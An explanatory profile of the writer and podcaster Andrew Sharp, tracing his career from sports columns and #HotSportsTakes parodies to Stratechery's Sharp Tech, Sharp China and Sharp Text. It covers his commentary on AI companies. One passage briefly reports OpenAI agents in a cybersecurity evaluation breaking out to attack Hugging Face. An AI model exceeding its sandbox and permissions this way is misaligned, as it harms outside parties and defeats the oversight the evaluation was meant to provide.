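# Andrew Sharp: from sportswriting to Sharp Tech and Sharp China

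## Who is Andrew Sharp, and what did he do as a sportswriter?

Andrew Sharp is an American writer and podcaster who lives in Washington, D.C. He works for Stratechery, Ben Thompson's subscription publication on the business and strategy of technology. He hosts two podcasts there, Sharp Tech with Thompson and Sharp China with Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism. He also writes a column site called Sharp Text and hosts Greatest of All Talk, a show about the National Basketball Association (NBA), with the basketball writer Ben Golliver. Before this, he spent about ten years as a sportswriter and two as a lawyer.

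Sharp, in *About Andrew Sharp*, sets out the career in order. With dates from his employers and the press, it runs as follows:

- **About 2009 to 2013:** SB Nation, Vox Media's network of sports blogs.
- **2013 to October 2015:** Grantland, ESPN's site for long articles on sport and popular culture.
- **Early 2016 to October 2019:** Sports Illustrated, writing about the NBA and co-hosting the podcast Open Floor, with law school at Georgetown in the same years.
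- **After October 2019:** Greatest of All Talk, with Golliver.
- **Two years up to 2022:** legal practice in Washington.
- **September 2022:** Stratechery, with the public launch of Sharp Tech.
- **November 2022:** Sharp China. Greatest of All Talk joined Stratechery later.
- **October 2025:** Sharp Text.

### SB Nation and Troll Tuesdays

Sharp names SB Nation as his first employer, and the Sports Illustrated author page *Andrew Sharp* lists him as working in the trade since 2009, which suggests he started at SB Nation that year. SB Nation began as a fan's blog about the Oakland Athletics baseball team and grew into a flagship site with hundreds of smaller ones, each for fans of a single professional or college team. Benjamin Mullin, who covered the company for Poynter (2017), gave a commercial reason for its tone. Unlike ESPN, CBS and Fox, SB Nation had no rights to broadcast games, so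 its editors made it the place where fans talked.

Sharp wrote opinion columns for that audience. In January 2012 he published one on why it was okay to hate Tim Tebow, the Denver Broncos quarterback whose public Christianity had helped make him a national craze. In *Tim Tebow*, a reply on Bleacher Report, King (2012) called the column excellent and complained only that everyone had already got the message. The passage King quoted lists bad theme songs, historic television ratings, a gallery of Tebow's imaginary celebrity babies, and the 43 percent of Americans who attributed his wins to divine intervention. In that passage, at least, Sharp criticized the coverage more than the quarterback.

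That same year he began writing hot takes on purpose, although he disliked them. Sportswriters use the term for deliberately provocative opinion pieces that are usually moralising and thinly argued. In a 2014 email to The Bowdoin Orient, the student newspaper at Bowdoin College in Maine, Sharp explained how the series began. He and his colleagues kept coming across columns that seemed to exist only to make readers angry. His editor, Spencer Hall, suggested that SB Nation run some that trolled readers openly, to see what happened, and asked Sharp to write the first. Hall was a college sports blogger whom SB Nation had made its first editorial director in 2012, according to Awful Announcing, a site that covers sports media.

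Sharp wrote the piece in the voice of a 1970s sportswriter, though he could not remember why, and kept the voice for the columns that followed, which SB Nation called Troll Tuesdays. He celebrated Notre Dame football and Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who lost seven Tour de France titles in a doping case that year. He also attacked Santa Claus and the small colleges that upset favourites in the March basketball tournament.

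### Grantland and #HotSportsTakes

Sharp took the joke to Grantland in 2013. Bill Simmons, a Boston blogger who became a bestselling author and broadcaster, had started the site at ESPN two years earlier. It was named after Grantland Rice, a famous early twentieth-century sportswriter. Roberts (2015), in *Here's why ESPN is shutting down Grantland*, ranked it among ESPN's most prestigious products, though not its most read.

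The series was now called #HotSportsTakes and carried a standing notice that the site would occasionally "attempt to write the worst sports column on earth". One of the earliest, Grantland's *It's the Ninth Inning of His Life, and LeBron Is Striking Out*, appeared in June 2013, while LeBron James and the Miami Heat were playing the San Antonio Spurs in the NBA Finals, which Miami went on to win. Sharp writes as a columnist who starts from an old coach's line about the heart of a champion and decides that the Spurs have heart and James has none. The columnist forgives the golfer Phil Mickelson for losing the U.S. Open that week because champions sometimes falter, then refuses James the same excuse. He says that there is no I in class but that there is one in the middle of "King James". He also compares James to the slugger who strikes out in the comic poem "Casey at the Bat", and confuses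 the fictional Casey with the real baseball figure Casey Stengel.

When the Orient's writer asked for a formula, Sharp started with feigned concern for the future of America and of sports fans. He said it also needed horrible puns and some tone-deaf celebration of scrappy athletes as icons. The ingredient he considered most important was dehumanising commentary on stars who slip up. If a player makes a mistake or loses a big game, the columnist questions his entire character, ties the failure to the decline of a generation and lectures grown men about values. The Orient's writer suggested adding a scorching one-sentence paragraph.

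Sharp's parodies were convincing enough that one column praising Mike Krzyzewski, the basketball coach at Duke University, ended up on Krzyzewski's official Facebook page as if it were sincere. This was very likely *Jim Boeheim Could Learn From the Coach K Way*, which Grantland published in February 2014. Boeheim, who coached Syracuse, had run onto the court screaming at the officials in the last seconds of a close game at Duke, and a referee had thrown him out. Sharp's fictional columnist is more disappointed than angry. He calls Krzyzewski a shepherd of young men, admits that he used to scream at players and berate reporters, and dismisses this as ancient history. He also piles up clichés, writing that a rising tide lifts all boats at Duke while Syracuse's captain has jumped overboard, and that Krzyzewski improves like a fine wine while Boeheim is left with sour grapes.

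The mistake is easy to understand. Nearly all the cruelty in the piece is aimed at Boeheim, so a Duke supporter who skipped the notice at the top would have found a corny but flattering column about a coach he admired. The James column, with its botched poetry, would have been much harder to mistake for a sincere one.

A student at Harvard tried to put a number on the badness. In November 2013 Ty Aderhold, in *How Bad are Andrew Sharp's #HotSportsTakes?*, ran the first 16 columns through the Flesch–Kincaid test for the Harvard Sports Analysis Collective, a sports-statistics club. The test estimates the American school grade a reader would need to have reached in order to follow a text:

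grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The 16 parody columns averaged 5.0, while Sharp's usual writing scored 7.5. Zach Lowe, Grantland's basketball analyst, scored 9.5, the highest of the site's writers whom Aderhold checked. The parodies ranged from 4.0, for one on the Los Angeles Dodgers, to 6.2, for one on the baseball player Alex Rodriguez. Sharp had padded the Rodriguez column with two speeches from Aaron Sorkin's television drama *The Newsroom*, and it scored 5.7 without them. Holly Anderson wrote one of the 16 as a guest, and the average is still 5.0 without hers.

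Aderhold offered all this as fun and called the formula a very rough measure. Complex subjects and scientific language raise the score, so a writer on statistics, such as Lowe, will outscore a commentator whatever the quality of the prose. Rick Reilly, a well-known columnist who wrote in earnest, had scored 5.2 in an earlier study by the club. Aderhold said in a footnote that this alone did not make Reilly a bad sportswriter, since writers with a broad audience should be expected to score lower. Aderhold also wrongly described the gap between 7.5 and 5.0 as a loss of readability, when a lower grade means an easier text. Still, the gap is large enough to show up in a crude measure, and it shows that Sharp changed his prose for the part as well as his opinions, using shorter sentences and plainer words.

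By 2014, Sharp thought the columns he parodied no longer quite existed, at least in the national press. He told The Bowdoin Orient that he carried on because the puns were fun. He doubted that his mockery had shamed anyone into writing better, but said it had helped his own work by making him more conscious of "not being a lazy hack".

Sharp's ordinary columns at Grantland covered football as well as basketball. The blogger Jason Kottke, in *posts about Andrew Sharp*, recommended his appreciation of Barry Sanders, the Detroit Lions running back. One passage centers on a 1990 remark by Bo Jackson, a star on the opposing team, who said he wanted to be just like Sanders when he grew up. Detroit had lost that day and had a dismal record, but people went home talking about Sanders. Sharp thought this described about half of Sanders's years in Detroit.

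In a more pointed column from the 2013–14 season, Sharp named Dwyane Wade, James's teammate in Miami, the best villain in the NBA, and argued that people who thought they hated James really hated Wade. His main charge was that Wade wanted credit for sacrificing the leading role to James, though he had done it out of self-interest. Miami New Times, a local paper, objected in *Is Dwyane Wade the Biggest Villain in the NBA?* Its writer pointed out that Wade had stayed with the team that drafted him and given up a status he could have kept for another decade. The writer thought Dwight Howard was a better candidate, as a star who let his ego get in the way of his talent, and asked people to stop going on about Wade's clothes.

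The last complaint is fair, because jokes about a player's short trousers are close to what #HotSportsTakes made fun of. But Sharp gave a reason for the dislike that a Miami fan could dispute. He also credited Wade with getting more out of his talent than perhaps any superstar in twenty years, while his parody columnist had no such praise for James.

### The end of Grantland

Simmons left in May 2015, after he and ESPN failed to agree on a new contract. Poynter (2015) reported that ESPN made Chris Connelly, a journalist who already contributed to several of its programmes, the interim editor. In early 2016, Sharp described the period to Ken Fang of Awful Announcing. He said that under Simmons the staff had been close, with time and freedom to develop stories and a rule against hiring unpleasant people. Simmons's departure was followed by "a really tough few months". Sharp said that people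 outside had not realised how much of Grantland was Simmons's doing, and that those who stayed worked twice as hard to keep it going. He also said that Grantland had added to Simmons's legacy by giving a lot of young writers their chance.

ESPN suspended publication of Grantland on 30 October 2015, a decision that affected about 40 people. ESPN said it would honour the writers' contracts and meant to use the sportswriters elsewhere in the company. Those who wrote about other subjects lost their jobs. Sharp's account should be read with some caution because he was speaking fondly of a former boss, but Roberts gave much the same explanation from outside. He wrote that several writers had already followed Simmons to a new venture, and that many observers had expected the closure from the day Simmons left. Thompson, who would later hire Sharp, was less sympathetic and wrote in Stratechery's *Why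 ESPN Was Justified in Killing Grantland* that the mistake had been Grantland's.

### Sports Illustrated and Open Floor

Sharp spent a couple of months away from the internet and then joined Sports Illustrated. He told Awful Announcing that its basketball staff, including Golliver, had much the same aims as Grantland's. He also said that Robert Mays, a Grantland colleague who had already moved to the magazine's football site, was happy there. Sharp was to report and write features, along with some columns. He stayed for about four years. His title was "senior writer" according to his own biography and "staff writer" according to the magazine's author page.

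In a preview of the 2019–20 season, Sharp argued that the success of the Philadelphia 76ers, who had enough talent to win the title, would depend on their centre, Joel Embiid. Other people were talking about the potential of Ben Simmons, a young guard, or the arrival of the veteran Al Horford. In another preview, Sharp wrote that size and athleticism had made Giannis Antetokounmpo of the Milwaukee Bucks a star and that his mentality would make him the best player in the league. Character is also a favourite subject of hot-take columnists, but Sharp used it here to predict how a player would develop.

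He was also podcasting by then. When Thompson launched Sharp Text in October 2025, he told Stratechery readers that Sharp had been a writer, "and a very good one", before Simmons persuaded a somewhat reluctant Sharp to become a podcaster. Thompson did not say when this happened, but it was presumably at Grantland, which had regular podcasts.

At Sports Illustrated, Sharp hosted Open Floor with Golliver, who had covered the NBA since 2007 and lived in Los Angeles, across the country from Sharp. The show's page, Golliver and Sharp's *Open Floor* (2016), advertised breakdowns of the biggest news and player moves from around the league. By January 2019, Sports Illustrated (2019) was advertising weekly analysis with guest appearances by some of the NBA's biggest names. The same page offered a reported series on the killing of the quarterback Steve McNair. That series told a single story, while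 Open Floor's hosts came back each week to discuss whatever had happened in the league. Sharp hosted the show until October 2019, when the magazine laid him off.

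## How did a laid-off sportswriter come to work for Stratechery?

### The cuts of October 2019

Sharp lost his job at Sports Illustrated in 2019, after the publisher Meredith sold the magazine to Authentic Brands Group, a branding company, for $110 million. Meredith had planned to keep running the print edition and the website, but in June Authentic licensed that work to the media company Maven. On 3 October Maven announced that it was cutting more than 40 jobs from a staff of 150, according to Associated Press' *Sports Illustrated cuts 40 out of 150 staff jobs* (2019). Maven also planned to add 200 contractors to cover college and professional teams, an arrangement similar to the network of team sites at SB Nation, where Sharp had started.

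That makes the cut a little over a quarter of the staff. Other accounts, including Thompson's early 2023 announcement, *Stratechery Plus Adds Greatest Of All Talk*, put it at half. Maven had some reason to make the layoffs sound small, but it gave a headcount on the day, while Thompson was recalling them more than three years later. He also called Maven the magazine's owner, but it held only the licence.

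By then Sharp had already studied law at Georgetown. He says he returned to journalism in 2022 after practising law for two years, so he must have started practising around 2020.

### A basketball show without advertising

Thompson first knew Sharp from listening to Open Floor. He liked the running jokes, which rewarded weekly listeners, and he and Sharp had become friends by the time the layoffs ended the show. He then met Golliver and pushed him and Sharp to start a new podcast of their own, without ads, that listeners would pay for. They called it Greatest of All Talk, or GOAT, after sports fans' abbreviation for "greatest of all time".

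Thompson wrote in early 2023 that this had happened four years before, which cannot be right, because Sports Illustrated still employed Sharp in early 2019. In a tweet on 2 October 2020, which survives on the *Greatest Of All Talk* page of upcarta, a recommendations site, Thompson said the show was making more than $100,000 six months after launching. That puts the launch in about April 2020, so the show was about three years old when he wrote the announcement.

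It was an odd time to start a basketball podcast. The NBA had suspended its season in March because of the pandemic and did not resume play until the end of July, on a closed campus at Walt Disney World in Florida. Golliver spent 93 days there and wrote a book about it, *Bubbleball*, according to Laughing Place's *ESPN Signs Veteran NBA Writer Ben Golliver to Multi-Year Deal* (2026).

A listener-funded podcast usually has a private feed with every full episode for subscribers and a public feed with clips and the occasional complete episode. Thompson told Gilbert and Rosenthal (2022) why he preferred subscriptions to selling single pieces in *Stratechery (with Ben Thompson)*, an episode of their business podcast Acquired. Someone who sells articles or episodes one at a time has to do the work first and then hope that people buy it. Subscribers pay in advance, so their money funds the work,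 and Thompson thinks they are buying regularity more than any one episode.

A show like this can also support itself with a small audience. At roughly $5 a month, about 1,700 subscribers would bring in $100,000 a year, while a podcast with 1,700 listeners would attract few advertisers. Thompson did not say in his tweet whether the $100,000 was a yearly rate or the total so far. He probably meant a yearly rate, since he described his own first thousand subscribers, at $100 each, as making him $100,000 a year.

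He also had a point to prove. The tweet mocked people who kept saying that subscriptions were fine for one kind of writer or another but would not work more widely. The sum was good for a new podcast, but two hosts had to share it, and both had other jobs. Golliver was covering the NBA for The Washington Post, and Sharp did legal work alongside GOAT for most or all of those two years.

### From law to Stratechery

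According to Thompson, Sharp decided that he wanted to come back to media, and Thompson "jumped at the opportunity" to work with him. Thompson did not say why Sharp left the law. Sharp talked about the change in early 2023 on the podcast Media Empires, in an episode called *Ins and Outs of Building a Successful Podcast Network*. Its running order lists less than two minutes on the move from law and nearly ten on the evolution of podcast networks. Other parts covered subscriptions and what technology media could learn from sports media. The programme introduced Sharp as someone building a network at Stratechery.

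Thompson's reasons for wanting a network are much clearer. He told Gilbert and Rosenthal in December 2022 that Stratechery's growth had levelled off over the previous couple of years. He partly blamed Twitter, which had begun to give less prominence to posts with links, but thought the bigger cause might be his own decision to release his articles in audio. Half of his subscribers now listened instead of reading, and they were less likely to cancel because they no longer felt guilty about twenty unread emails. But people who enjoy a podcast tend to go on to the next one rather than forward it or post a link, as they might with an article, so audio was bringing in fewer new subscribers.

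Thompson decided to put more into the subscription, which meant paying Sharp, and see whether growth would restart. The alternative was to raise the price and settle for the readers he had.

### How the bundle makes money

In September 2022 Thompson renamed the subscription Stratechery Plus. Stratechery's *Sharp Tech* lists what the subscription included at launch: Thompson's regular Updates, his interviews, the new podcast Sharp Tech, and Dithering, a podcast he makes with the Apple blogger John Gruber. The subscription cost $12 a month or $120 a year. Dithering had previously cost extra, so subscribers who already had it now paid less. Gilbert thought he was still paying $150 a year until Thompson told him about the credit on his account.

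Three months in, Thompson said, "Right now, the bundle is a joke, because it's mostly just me." A subscriber who tired of him had little reason to stay for either Sharp Tech or Dithering. Gilbert, who listened to both, had noticed that they gave him many of the same Thompson opinions, and he was more or less choosing whether he preferred to hear them with Sharp or with Gruber.

Sharp China, which arrived that November, was the first Stratechery product on which Thompson did not appear. He did not expect every subscriber to listen to it. He was thinking about churn, the share of subscribers who cancel in a given period. If that share stays constant from month to month, a subscriber's average worth is easy to work out:

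revenue per subscriber = monthly price ÷ monthly churn

Suppose, for illustration, that 4 percent of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber then stays for 25 months and pays $300 at the 2022 price. If only 3 percent cancel, the average subscriber stays for about 33 months and pays $400. A podcast that most subscribers ignore can therefore still pay for itself if the people who do listen stay subscribed longer.

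The bundle also made it easier to find an audience for a new show. Thompson considered this the hardest part of paid podcasting, since a podcast without a writer behind it has no articles for people to share. Passport, the subscription software he had commissioned, gives each listener a personal feed, so a link in one show's notes can add another show to the listener's podcast app without a second login. Sharp's programmes could draw on the audience Thompson had spent nine years building.

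Thompson recognized that more shows might overwhelm subscribers again or blur their idea of what Stratechery was. He admitted that he would probably have earned more by raising the price and hiring nobody. He went ahead partly because he worried about going stale, and partly because he was proud of having shown that one writer could live on newsletter subscriptions and wanted to do the same for podcasts. He said growth had picked up in the last couple of months, but this was his early impression of his own experiment, and a couple of months is too short to tell whether new subscribers will stay.

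By December 2025 the subscription price had risen to $15 a month or $150 a year, a quarter more than in 2022, according to Sharp Tech's show notes on the podcast directory Podfriend. By then subscribers were also getting GOAT and Jon Yu's podcast Asianometry, and Stratechery was still advertising the same collection in April 2026.

### GOAT joins, and Golliver's change of job

Thompson added GOAT to the bundle in early 2023. In the announcement, he said that every podcast already in it had more than 10,000 paid listeners, with thousands more on the free feeds. The figure is impressive for shows only a few months old, but Sharp China's paid listeners had subscribed to Stratechery Plus as a whole, and many of them presumably also listened to Sharp Tech.

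GOAT remained independent. Listeners could still subscribe directly, and anyone paying for both GOAT and Stratechery could cancel the separate GOAT subscription and add the show through Passport. The hosts stood to lose some direct income in return for a much larger potential audience. Thompson did not say how Stratechery would make up the lost income.

Golliver was still co-hosting in October 2025, when Stratechery listed the show under both names. In February 2026 The Washington Post closed its sports department, and Front Office Sports (2026) named Golliver among the writers laid off. By late May he had signed a multi-year contract with ESPN as a national senior writer on the NBA, according to Laughing Place. In June 2026 the show's public feed, Sharp's *Greatest Of All Talk*, listed only Sharp and said "Andrew Sharp is back". Golliver has probably left, and the ESPN contract may be the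 reason, but this is an inference from the timing and the listing. The show has continued, and a new episode was the latest podcast on Stratechery's site on 18 November, beside Thompson's *Nvidia Earnings; Office Convergence; OS Wars, AI Edition* (2026).

### Sharp Text

For his first three years at Stratechery, Sharp was mainly a podcaster. Sharp Text, which started in October 2025, gave him a regular column again. Sharp describes the site as an extension of the podcasts, with one article a week on basketball, technology or relations between the United States and China, usually on something already discussed on a show. He also invites questions by email and answers some there. The site may help with the problem Thompson described in 2022, since a column gives people something of Sharp's to forward.

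The first column was about the trade war and came out the week after China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons. In the newsletter that launched the site, Sharp recommended Stratechery's interview with Gracelin Baskaran, a specialist in critical minerals, as one of his favourites of the year. He warned that it would make people furious about American policy, and praised its account of what the United States would have to do to secure its own supply.

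Sharp discloses on the site that members of his family have invested in a critical minerals business, and that he had been advising them on geopolitics and strategy for two years as they tried to bring it into production. He owns no individual stocks and invests in index funds. His family's investment is worth keeping in mind when he calls for more American mining and refining, though it doesn't make his argument about rare earths wrong.

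He has roughly kept to the weekly schedule. In early December 2026, the menu on Thompson's site listed three columns from November: "X Marks the Rot"; "Jensen Huang Was Always Going to Lose", about the head of the chipmaker Nvidia; and "Wizards Groundhog Day", about Washington's basketball team.

### Advertising after all

In January 2026 John Collison, the president of the payments company Stripe, interviewed Thompson. In his introduction to the transcript, *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*, Thompson listed his scepticism about bundles in the future among the topics. Nine months later Stripe became Stratechery's exclusive sponsor.

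Thompson (2026) announced the deal on 21 October in *Presented by Stripe*, where he wrote that he had always planned to combine subscriptions with advertising. He had tried sponsors in 2014 and given up, because selling ads for a one-person business with a small audience was a waste of time. Twelve years later he had a large audience and a team. He said the contract left him complete editorial independence, and he promised to disclose the relationship wherever it might matter. He conceded that he had never been truly objective about Stripe, because his business depends on its software and he is friends with its founders.

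Because of the change, Sharp and Thompson now discuss the sponsor's topic of the week on Sharp Tech, with an acknowledgment at the start of the episode and an ad at the end. Thompson did not include Sharp China or GOAT in his list of the main places for ads. In the same announcement, he said that Sharp Tech would become a video show. He also said that Sharp would fly to Wisconsin every week, when possible, to record it in a studio at Thompson's home, a passage that the blogger Reece (2026) quoted with some amazement.

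## What does Sharp do on Sharp Tech, and what has he said about AI companies?

### A host who asks and an analyst who answers

Sharp and Thompson had been making Sharp Tech for about seven weeks before Thompson (2022) announced it to Stratechery's readers in September. The announcement listed six existing episodes. The first, from 4 August, covered Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the history of the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories in the US. Later episodes covered Meta, Apple, TikTok, Google and Netflix. "What AI Is Today and What It Might Be Tomorrow" came out on 13 September, eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

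Thompson promised one free episode a week, plus one for subscribers built on listeners' questions and feedback. The show still answers listeners' questions but offers fewer free episodes. The podcast app Metacast lists 30 episodes between January and early May 2025. Eight last an hour or more, and the other 22 last between 9 and 16 minutes, which suggests that the shorter ones are free previews of paid episodes. Subjects in those months included DeepSeek, tariffs, AI companions and the reasons language models struggle with sports statistics. The hosts also soundly rejected a proposal for AI officiating in the NBA. In a November 2026 note in Thompson and Sharp's *2026.46* (2026), Sharp was still pointing subscribers to a Sunday mailbag episode.

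Many episodes start from something Thompson has written that week. Sharp opens the show, chooses the first topic and asks the questions. He calls himself the show's "resident normie", slang for an ordinary person among enthusiasts.

A free preview from 10 July 2026 shows how Sharp does the job. That Tuesday, Thompson had published an article in the voice of a Mark Zuckerberg who was better at explaining Meta to investors. The machine transcript in StationLM's *(Preview) Meta and Its Messaging Problem, The XBOX Reset* (2026) doesn't label the speakers, but who is talking is nearly always obvious. Sharp first asks what prompted the article and why Thompson chose that form. He then tentatively reads it as saying that Zuckerberg doesn't fully grasp how good Meta's position is. Thompson replies that he probably does. In Thompson's view, Zuckerberg is vaguely embarrassed to run the greatest advertising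 company in history and keeps trying to turn it into something else.

When Thompson offers to lay out his whole thesis, Sharp asks instead for the opposite case, that Meta has mishandled the last two years, since people have spent one or two years worrying about its AI spending. Thompson concedes that something went badly wrong with Llama 4, one of Meta's language models. He also says that Meta lost members of the Llama team to the AI company Mistral, and that Yann LeCun, a legend in the field, was the wrong person for Meta. But he never makes the case Sharp asked for, and soon returns to defending the investment. He argues that Meta can make good use of a technology that is often wrong, because it serves trillions of ads a year and most of them don't work. A system whose ads succeeded 0.2 percent of the time might still be the best on earth.

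A few minutes later, Sharp says he sympathises with the investors, because Zuckerberg's first post on X since 2023 was about a coding model. Sharp also says he doesn't fully understand why Meta is releasing one. Thompson thinks Meta should build its own coding model, because it writes a lot of code, reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Anthropic's models, and can use the same abilities to generate ads. But he agrees that it is "asinine" for Meta to present itself as a coding company, and tells Sharp that the timing of the post is a great point.

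Sharp then asks what an angry investor would want Meta to do with the money, which he calls "probably a stupid normie question". Thompson says share buybacks. He then compares Zuckerberg to someone who has an ocean to himself but insists on jumping into a lake that belongs to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The question was a good one because Thompson's claim that Meta has a messaging problem depends on the spending being sound, which the investors doubted. Sharp raised their doubt three times in about twenty minutes without quite adopting it. This is useful in an interviewer, but it makes his own opinions hard to learn from the podcast. They are easier to find in his columns and in Stratechery's Friday email digest for subscribers, where he and Thompson usually sign their recommendations separately.

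### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Sharp's first big AI story as a columnist was the dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the American military. According to a Hoover Institution discussion, the two agreed in the summer of 2024 on a contract to use Claude in classified work. By early 2026 they were in a public standoff over the limits Anthropic wanted to keep on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

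Sharp wrote about it in a March 2026 column, "The End of the World As We Know It", and summarised his case in that week's digest (Sharp and Thompson, 2026). He drew on American history to argue that the government has leaned on private businesses before and that the businesses have often challenged it in court. He did not find the tension particularly surprising, given how much AI matters to national security. He said he cared more about how exhausting he found the way everyone processes political controversies, with warnings about a dire American future now appearing online every day.

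In the summary, Sharp did not say which side should give way. Thompson was much blunter in his own article that week, calling Anthropic's concerns legitimate but its position intolerable. Sharp recommended Thompson's interview with Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, as the best treatment of the issues he had seen. He liked its detail. Allen and Thompson compared AI with nuclear weapons, and Allen explained how the military uses autonomous weapons and how military contracting works.

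Precedent can show that a conflict is normal without showing that the government is right. Some of the businesses that went to court won, as the steel companies did in 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing their mills. The Renovator's *The Pentagon vs. Claude* raises a more basic objection. It also tries to avoid alarmism, but argues that neither a defence secretary using arbitrary power nor a private company should decide whether Americans live with mass AI surveillance and killer robots. On this view, precedent isn't reassuring, because the public has no say whichever side wins.

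Sharp may well be right that the daily warnings are exhausting, but people can tire of a true warning. Thompson made a similar point a month later about Anthropic's statement that its new model was too powerful to release. He thought the company's history gave reason for cynicism, but added that the wolf does come at the end of the story of the boy who cried wolf.

### Altman, Musk and the press

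In April 2026 The New Yorker published a 16,000-word profile of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. In his digest with Thompson that week, Sharp called it an exhaustive recital of questions that people had been asking about Altman for more than a decade. He wrote that it was "effectively a well-written Wikipedia entry" with a predetermined conclusion, which he considered typical of too much technology coverage. He thought there were more dramatic questions to ask than whether Altman is a good person, but he did not list them in the note.

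In the same digest, Sharp praised The New York Times for the deliberate choices, such as an early paywall, that had carried it through the internet era, so his complaint was not about old media in general. His objection to the profile is closer to the one behind #HotSportsTakes, where he mocked columnists who judge a star's character first and then collect the evidence.

The best answer to him is the reporting in the profile. An unsigned summary, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, describes the profile's account of some seventy pages of messages, personnel documents and notes that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, compiled for other board members in 2023. Sutskever alleged that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and the board and deceived them about safety procedures. The first item on a list of Altman's patterns was "Lying". Sutskever told one board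 member that he didn't think Altman should "have his finger on the button".

These allegations concern Altman's character, but they also concern whether a board can supervise a chief executive it doesn't believe, which matters even to readers who don't care what he is like. Sharp could still reply that the story was already known in outline, since the board had fired Altman in 2023 for not being candid with it and he was back within days.

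A few weeks later, Sharp himself wrote about Altman's honesty in a column on Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and, by OpenAI's count, gave it $38 million before he left the board in 2018. Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) explains that he sued in 2024, accusing Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and change OpenAI's structure. He also sought damages, which he said should go to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. His side put them in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said that Musk, who also owned a competitor, xAI, was jealous and regretted leaving.

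Sharp wrote of the OpenAI trial that "Musk is wrong here and he should lose," in a passage that Reece (2026) quoted with approval. Musk's lawyers had spent two weeks trying to focus the jury on Altman's dishonesty, but Sharp thought that, at least on the facts of the case, Musk was "the most dishonest character in that courtroom". That judgment covers only the evidence at trial, not what either man is like elsewhere. Reece says that Sharp worked through the text messages and other details of the dispute, and also discussed OpenAI's founding.

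Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, gave the best argument for Musk's side. He distrusted both parties and found Musk's motives suspect, but he wrote in *Three thoughts on the Musk-OpenAI lawsuit* that Musk "has a point" because OpenAI had repeatedly promised, in legal documents and in public, to be a nonprofit for the benefit of humanity. He cited a 2017 video in which Altman said OpenAI had chosen that structure so that it would never make decisions to benefit shareholders. Max Chafkin, in Bloomberg's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026), thought both sides seemed to be giving up the moral high ground.

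Sharp and Marcus can both be right, since Musk could be giving a false account of his dealings with OpenAI even if OpenAI had also broken its promises to the public. The court ruled against Musk, as KQED noted in *Musk v. Altman Was Peak Silicon Valley Theatrics*, so the case ended as Sharp thought it should. The ruling alone does not settle who was more honest or whether OpenAI kept its word.

### AI risk and AI at work

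Sharp has said much less about whether AI itself is dangerous. His clearest comment came in July 2026, after OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In Thompson and Sharp's *The Copium Wars*, that week's digest, he joked about the story's vocabulary, which included "Hugging Face", "sandboxing" (running software in a sealed-off environment) and "the paper clip problem" (a thought experiment about an AI that pursues making paper clips at the expense of everything else).

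He then recommended Thompson's article on the incident, saying it would explain where OpenAI appeared to have gone wrong and why the mess was "arguably reassuring" about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. This is weak evidence of Sharp's own view. He was introducing an argument by Thompson, who had called the takeaways "more encouraging than people realize", and he hedged with "arguably" and gave no reason of his own.

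He was also writing in the week of the news. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that lawmakers began to take an interest as more details emerged. Its writer called the incident a cyberattack by OpenAI and complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. Thompson had called it an accident, but an attack that nobody at the company intended may be more worrying than a deliberate one.

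Sharp and Thompson discussed "normies and AI risk" in June 2025, according to Sharp Tech's show notes, but the notes don't record what either of them said. The firm opinions on record about safety policy are also mostly Thompson's. In September 2026, for example, Thompson dismissed a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to pace the development of the most advanced models. He called it unrealistic and mostly geared to political control of AI, but nothing shows that Sharp agrees.

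There is even less on record from Sharp about AI and legal work, although he practiced law for two years and Thompson has no such experience. In early 2025 the show discussed OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that writes research reports, and took listeners' questions about how AI might change white-collar jobs. Sharp may have drawn on his time as a lawyer in those episodes, but he has no clear position on record about how AI will affect the profession.

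### A bet on data centres

Sharp made one testable prediction about AI, which was that the backlash against new data centres would "ultimately be a non-issue", like many other internet movements that had once looked overwhelming. He wrote this in Thompson's digest of 28 August 2026. By that summer, opposition had spread across the United States, and he and Thompson had spent a whole episode on it. Sharp wrote that it was time to "zag" now that people in tech were seriously worried. He gave his reasons in that week's column, "Halt and Catch Ire".

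The November election results went against this view. Opponents of data centres won nearly every relevant local ballot measure, and the only exception Thompson could find was in North Dakota. Texas elected a governor who had promised to halt data centre construction, and the incumbent she beat had already declared a moratorium on new permits in September. In Wisconsin, data centres were by far the most common topic of the campaign ads Thompson saw during baseball games, and candidates of both parties accused each other of supporting them.

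Thompson also gave a reason why this movement may differ from the ones Sharp had in mind. When American companies moved factories to China, the workers and towns that lost out had no say. A data centre needs local permission, so people who dislike AI can block it. A refused permit or a moratorium stays in force until someone reverses it, whereas an online movement can fade once people lose interest.

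Sharp made a prediction about how long the backlash would last, and we can't judge that from one election. Thompson did not call the opposition permanent. He noted that citizens have often demanded a result while opposing what it takes to produce it, and that the demand has won out. If that happens again, Sharp will have been right about the long run, but by November the backlash had already grown well beyond an internet movement.

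## What does Sharp do on Sharp China, and what has he argued about chips and Beijing?

### A specialist and an outsider

Bill Bishop, Sharp's co-host on Sharp China, is a former media executive who co-founded MarketWatch.com in the late 1990s and spent more than a decade in China before moving to Washington in 2015. He reads Chinese fluently and has published Sinocism since 2012. ChinaFile's *An Evening with Bill Bishop* (2013) repeated the journalist Evan Osnos's description of him as "the China watcher's China watcher."

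Stratechery and Sinocism launched the podcast in November 2022, initially for subscribers to either publication. A week later Thompson announced it publicly and released a free episode on "dynamic zero-COVID", the Chinese government's policy of stamping out every outbreak with lockdowns and mass testing. The government abandoned that policy in December, so the show had a major story to cover in its first weeks.

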